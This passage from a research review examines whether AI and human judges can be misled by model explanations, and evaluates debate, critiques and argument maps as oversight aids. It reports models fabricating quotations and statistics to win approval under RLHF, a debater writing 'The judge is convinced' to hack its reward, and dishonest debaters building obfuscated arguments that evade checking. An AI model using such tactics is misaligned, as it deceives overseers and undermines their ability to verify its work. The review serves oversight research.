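| Step-by-step rationale | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.58 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.59 |

A plain justification misled the judges as much as a persuasive argument did. The researchers also had three models rate how rhetorical each technique was, and the ratings did not correlate with how much each one misled the judges. The rejection of wrong answers fell by 15 points when arguments used threats, the technique rated most rhetorical, and by 14 points when they simply packed in information, the technique rated least rhetorical.

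Balanced accuracy hardly changed because the judges became more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. An explanation had to support the particular answer to have this effect, since generic filler made the judges slightly more likely to reject an answer.

Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was attached. Their capability may partly explain this, although Luna was below average at answering the questions itself. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) reports a similar split on factual and mathematical questions without images. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Strong judges could partly use the reasoning as evidence, but convincing-looking reasoning still sometimes misled them.

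Making judges immune to argument altogether would be a mistake. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models argue legal cases before model judges. In all eight match-ups, advocates who received a summary of the arguments from the original case won more often than those who didn't. The judges were therefore responding at least partly to legal substance, as judges should.

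### Training on human approval

In these experiments, researchers added the flaws or rhetoric on purpose. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary training could produce misleading arguments by itself in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually using a second model to predict the ratings.

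Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely made the outputs more correct, but people accepted more of the wrong ones. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

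Some of the trained model's arguments contained subtle causal fallacies, but it also misled people in ways that didn't involve fallacies. It quoted passages selectively and made up evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Its incorrect programs were harder to read than before training, and they often passed the few simple tests that evaluators had time to write.

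*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became a standard reference for the danger of training on human approval, but its main result is now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute the general idea that training on human feedback can reward misleading people.

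If the problems were confined to the training, the human ratings still show that careful, paid readers accepted many wrong answers under time pressure, including over 40% of those from the models before RLHF. But the ratings are no longer evidence that standard training makes readers accept more wrong answers.

### Where a warning could help

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether people recognise bad arguments. Each of 369 people read a debate between two models about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used fallacies, jargon, extra length, or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to give more weight to what they read first. On average, these tactics moved people 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The estimate for fallacies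 alone was 7.1 points, but the confidence interval runs from −3.9 to 18.0, so fallacies may have had no effect. Speaking order mattered more, as people picked the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

After giving their verdicts, people said which side they thought had been biased. Those who correctly identified the side ruled for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But only 30% identified the side, and only 11% could name its tactic. Some people may also have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

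A reader who discounts the side that uses tricks won't necessarily be right more often. By design, that side accused the real culprit in half of the manipulated debates. A fallacy warning in those debates would have pushed people towards the innocent suspect.

General warnings have had mixed results with models. Hwang and colleagues told one Qwen judge to ignore any attempt at persuasion. This weakened some techniques, including appeals to consistency, but did little against others. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make persuasion more effective, because the judge repeated the persuasive claims in its own justification. When Cai and colleagues told judges to decide conservatively, one model's rate of rejecting wrong answers rose by 23 points and another's fell by 1.

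In Park and colleagues' tests, the model judge found more missing steps when the prompt was more specific. It caught 31% of them when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt described the three types of flaw. It wrongly flagged 20% of the sound explanations in both cases. When asked only about missing steps, it caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations. The three types aren't textbook fallacies, but the result suggests that a short list of flaws to look for can help a model judge when the list matches the flaws present.

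A list of fallacies fits best when the persuasion works through the form of the argument. An overseer could use a detector to find the sentence with the mathematics expert's endorsement and delete it before a judge reads the solution, without losing anything of value. A warning about equivocation could identify the word whose meaning changes. None of these experiments tested either method, and neither would help against an invented statistic or a plain, well-written explanation of a wrong answer. Even after the expert's endorsement was deleted, the judge would still have to find the mathematical error in the solution.

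## Critiques, debates and argument maps as help for judges

In the hall problem, the model's answer of £15.44 per seat is wrong because of a mistake in step 2. A critique, a debate or an argument map could help a judge check this solution. A critique is a comment from another reader, such as "Step 2 is wrong, because 80% of 180 is 144." In a debate, one model defends £15.44, another argues against it, and the judge reads both. An argument map is a diagram of the links between the steps, so it shows what else would fail if step 2 were wrong, but not whether step 2 is wrong.

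Argument mining could produce the argument map or break a long speech into separate claims. A fallacy detector could act as a critic or add warnings to a debate.

### Early experiments

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models on debates in which two models take turns making short statements and a person decides which was more truthful and useful. A judge who can't check a whole answer may still be able to check the point the debaters end up disagreeing on. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models arguing about a large change to a program. The models narrow the dispute until the judge only has to check which version of a library is installed.

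In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The models also made up some problems. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own outputs were harder to criticise.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer to a judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a passage the judge couldn't see. The advantage shrank when the judge could see the passage, so some of it probably came from the quotations. Many experiments comparing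 the two methods made the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it would if the model argued for the answer it would have given.

### What a critic adds when the judge can see everything

An overseer reading a reasoning trace has the whole text, so experiments without a hidden passage are more relevant. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve 976 programming problems or 120 abstract grid puzzles. A second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the first copy's defence of its solution. Neither copy had to argue for a position it didn't hold, and the researchers could check every solution automatically.

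The table shows the change in the judge's macro-F1 with debate compared with consultancy. The last two columns come from a review of transcripts with correct verdicts and give the share in which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
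| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later rounds, in which the two sides answered each other, the judges in the top three rows gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

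Letting a debater reply to its opponent may matter more in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model called Alice learned from a judge's verdicts, with or without an opponent called Bob. With a weakened judge, letting Alice reply to Bob raised accuracy almost to the level that the normal judge achieved without the reply. Without an opponent, Alice learned to write remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

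The gains in the table also depend on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the Qwen gain on code fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The original prompt encouraged scepticism and made the judge reject many correct solutions, so part of the larger gain came from a poor baseline.

### Checking a critique or taking it on trust

*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a program that had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a requested total. The program rejected a total as impossible only if it was smaller than n, but the true minimum is 2n − 1, or 5 for three nodes. Without a critic, the judge went through the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. The critic stated the correct minimum and gave an input on which the program would fail. The judge then worked out the minimum itself, traced the program with three nodes and a total of 3, and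 rejected it.

A fallacy detector might fairly have labelled the judge's first check a hasty generalisation from a few samples. The judge would then have known to try more inputs, but not which ones.

In another case, a program gave the right output for every n ≥ 1 but failed at n = 0, and the critic's objection identified this failure. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, produced a table of checks that looked thorough, but the row for n = 0 relied on a special case that wasn't in the code, and the judge confidently dismissed the objection. A judge that doesn't really check can dismiss a true objection or accept one that the critic made up.

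Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check. Because they tested only five pairs of models, this is no more than a plausible hypothesis. Both conditions failed together in the bottom two rows, so the study can't show which matters more. The researchers sensibly suggest measuring both conditions on a small set of labelled examples before relying on a critic. An overseer could test a fallacy detector the same way. The detector would need to be more accurate than the judge alone, and its warnings would need to give the judge something to check.

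In pilot debates about mathematics, models often reached correct answers through illogical steps, so a true criticism of the reasoning could lead the judge to reject a correct answer. Elasky and colleagues therefore decided that final answers in mathematics were a poor test of debate.

### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also tested people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

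The rise was statistically significant, but people who guessed again would have been expected to reach 50%. After the debate, more than two in five were wrong. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where the score rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that result has a p-value of 1.0, so it is no evidence of a real effect.

Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance.

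In the main protocols of both 2026 studies, judges received ordinary text without fallacy labels or argument maps. Researchers could test whether either tool helps judges by giving some of them the same debates with labels or maps attached.

### When nobody can find the false step

A critic can help a judge only by finding a flaw. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe "obfuscated arguments", which are wrong arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. They had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often construct such an argument.

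Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published its factors, but a quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is:

1. The debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, apart from itself.
2. If both claims are true, the number is prime. The honest debater knows that it isn't, so at least one claim must be false, but can't tell which.
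3. The debate moves to one of the claims. The dishonest debater splits that range of numbers into smaller ranges and claims that each is free of factors.
4. After many rounds, the judge checks one tiny range. It almost certainly contains no factor, so the dishonest debater turns out to be right about it.

The honest debater can't steer the debate to the right range, because anyone who could do that reliably would be able to factor the number.

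Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks ten at random has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. An honest argument with 1,000 true steps would look the same. An opponent could claim of either argument that one step is wrong but that they don't know which.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes, so failing to find the false claim proves little. Their physics arguments had no similar flaw for the honest debater to point out. To build an argument like those, a debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues for that claim in the same way, and so on. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending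 something true or has a stock of plausible false claims to build on.

Naming fallacies doesn't solve this problem. The argument about RSA-2048 is valid, since its two premises imply its conclusion, but at least one premise is false. Even a perfect fallacy detector would not flag it, and a perfect argument map would show all the ranges without marking any that contain a factor.

Barnes and Christiano did find a remedy for a trick that resembles the motte and bailey fallacy, in which an arguer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. They proposed saving a copy of the debater at each statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't choose the meaning that later proves most convenient. This forces a dishonest debater to commit to a meaning or be caught in an inconsistency, and the judge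 doesn't need to recognise the fallacy.

Checking every step would expose an obfuscated argument, but an overseer who could do that wouldn't need a debate. Checking every step is also often impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version of an AI's reasoning that a person can follow may be too long to write out, even when the AI's own computation is short.

### Prover-estimator debate

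Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which the side making the argument has to find the mistake. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability instead of choosing one to attack. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and human judgement settles the final one. If the prover is right about the direction of an error, it gains more the larger the error is, and the estimator loses the same amount.

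Suppose a dishonest prover splits the search for RSA-2048's smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that all ten are empty. The estimator knows that exactly one range contains the factor, but not which. It can be certain that the prover's claim is false and still give each range a 90% chance of being empty. To get a large reward, the prover must name a range for which 90% is badly wrong, and it doesn't know one. If it picks an empty range, the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If it obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to at most one point.

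Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, keep a dishonest prover from winning, using computation comparable to the prover's. To show that an honest prover can win, they also assume that it can answer the subclaims correctly and that its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't overturn the conclusion.

The number ρ measures stability. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the positive studies would have to be flawed before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. For a proof that needs all of its 100 steps, ρ is 100, because a 1% risk of error in each step could add up to certain failure.

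This is a serious limitation for technical reasoning, since a proof often needs all its steps. A prover could lower ρ by splitting the proof into two halves, then splitting each half, and so on. But that adds rounds, and the reward that the theorem guarantees to an honest prover shrinks by a factor of ρ with each round. If the prover can't find a stable way to split up a correct argument, the protocol rejects the argument because it can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one.

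The result is a theorem about idealised debaters. It assumes that human judgement of the final subclaim is right and that training finds the best strategies. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 revision corrects it. The protocol doesn't need argument mining because the prover has to list its own subclaims.

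### Do argument maps make people more accurate?

Ordinary reasoning traces don't come with a list of subclaims, but argument mining could extract a graph of them for the judge to read. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a display improves accuracy. Each of 125 students checked ten solutions to grade-school math problems in one of four formats. One solution was correct, and the other nine each contained a different type of error.

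| Format | Right verdict | False step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on both measures of accuracy. The graph's lead over the other two on verdicts wasn't statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. The interactive formats shared other features, including a summary of the problem and a consistent colour for each variable, so the arrows may not be the reason accuracy improved.

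The verdict scores are hard to interpret because nine in ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, above the average for students who had the graph. Locating the false step is a better test because this strategy doesn't help with it, and students scored 19 points higher on it with the graph than with plain text. But each student saw only one sound solution, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms. The solutions had four to seven steps, and the software built each graph from a version in which the steps and variables were already tagged. A graph extracted from a trace with hundreds of steps would contain more mistakes and be harder to read.

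*When the Chain Breaks* describes a tool for those longer traces that combines a diagram with automatic error flags. The 16 people who tried it gave it 6.25 out of 7 for locating false steps. Chen and colleagues had no comparison group, so these ratings measure satisfaction, not whether people found more errors. One participant, a mathematics student, followed the red links back from a wrong answer to a subtraction in which the model had failed to reduce a digit after borrowing from it. But the software had already marked that step as false, so the flag may have helped more than the diagram.

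On 13 traces, the software caught an average of 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt caught 66%, and 43% of its flags were correct. Users found the diagram hard to follow where many links crossed, and one said finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents an editable map of the arguments in a collection of documents. The map separates the evidence for a claim from the warrant, the often unstated rule that makes the evidence relevant. In one demonstration, a researcher examines the claim that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The map shows 16 pieces of evidence for the claim and 4 against it, but 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice. The claim therefore depends on a warrant that none of the papers states, that results in mice carry over to people. Once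 the map displays this warrant, the researcher can question it without calling it a fallacy.

Vink and colleagues wrote that demonstration themselves. Their user study consisted of guided walkthroughs with four professionals, who liked being able to trace claims to their sources. It didn't measure whether the professionals reached better conclusions. A lawyer in the study said a Supreme Court ruling outweighs rulings from lower courts, so counting arrows for and against a claim would mislead. Vink and colleagues also warn that a coherent map is not evidence of sound reasoning.

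A newer system, *Glassbox* (2026), draws maps of a model's own reasoning. Its developers first tested whether producing a map makes the model's answers less accurate. Accuracy mostly stayed close to that of ordinary step-by-step reasoning, with drops of about five points in the worst cases. They plan to study whether the maps help people find planted errors.

### Teaching people to spot fallacies

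Training judges to recognise fallacies is an alternative to giving them a detector. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tutor that discusses a fallacious passage with a learner who believes it. One passage argues that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend was involved in scandals. The tutor asks the learner for evidence, then for the assumption that connects the evidence to the claim, and offers a rebuttal once the learner has given a complete argument.

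Twenty people talked to this tutor and to an ordinary chatbot instructed to teach the same thing. They rated the tutor 4.15 out of 5 for helpfulness and the chatbot 3.35. Shi and colleagues don't report testing whether anyone got better at spotting fallacies, so the study shows that people preferred the tutor but not that they learned more from it.

The tutor's firmness could also be a problem. In conversations with simulated students, it held its position 88% of the time, versus 9% for the chatbot, and Shi and colleagues count changing position as a failure. But the human study used two passages that participants had judged logically valid. Since annotators often disagree about whether a political argument is fallacious, a tutor that never changes its position may sometimes teach people to reject a reasonable one. A better test would give learners both fallacies and sound arguments of the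 same form, before and after the lessons. Otherwise, learners who had only become more suspicious, like Boudry's students, would seem to have improved.
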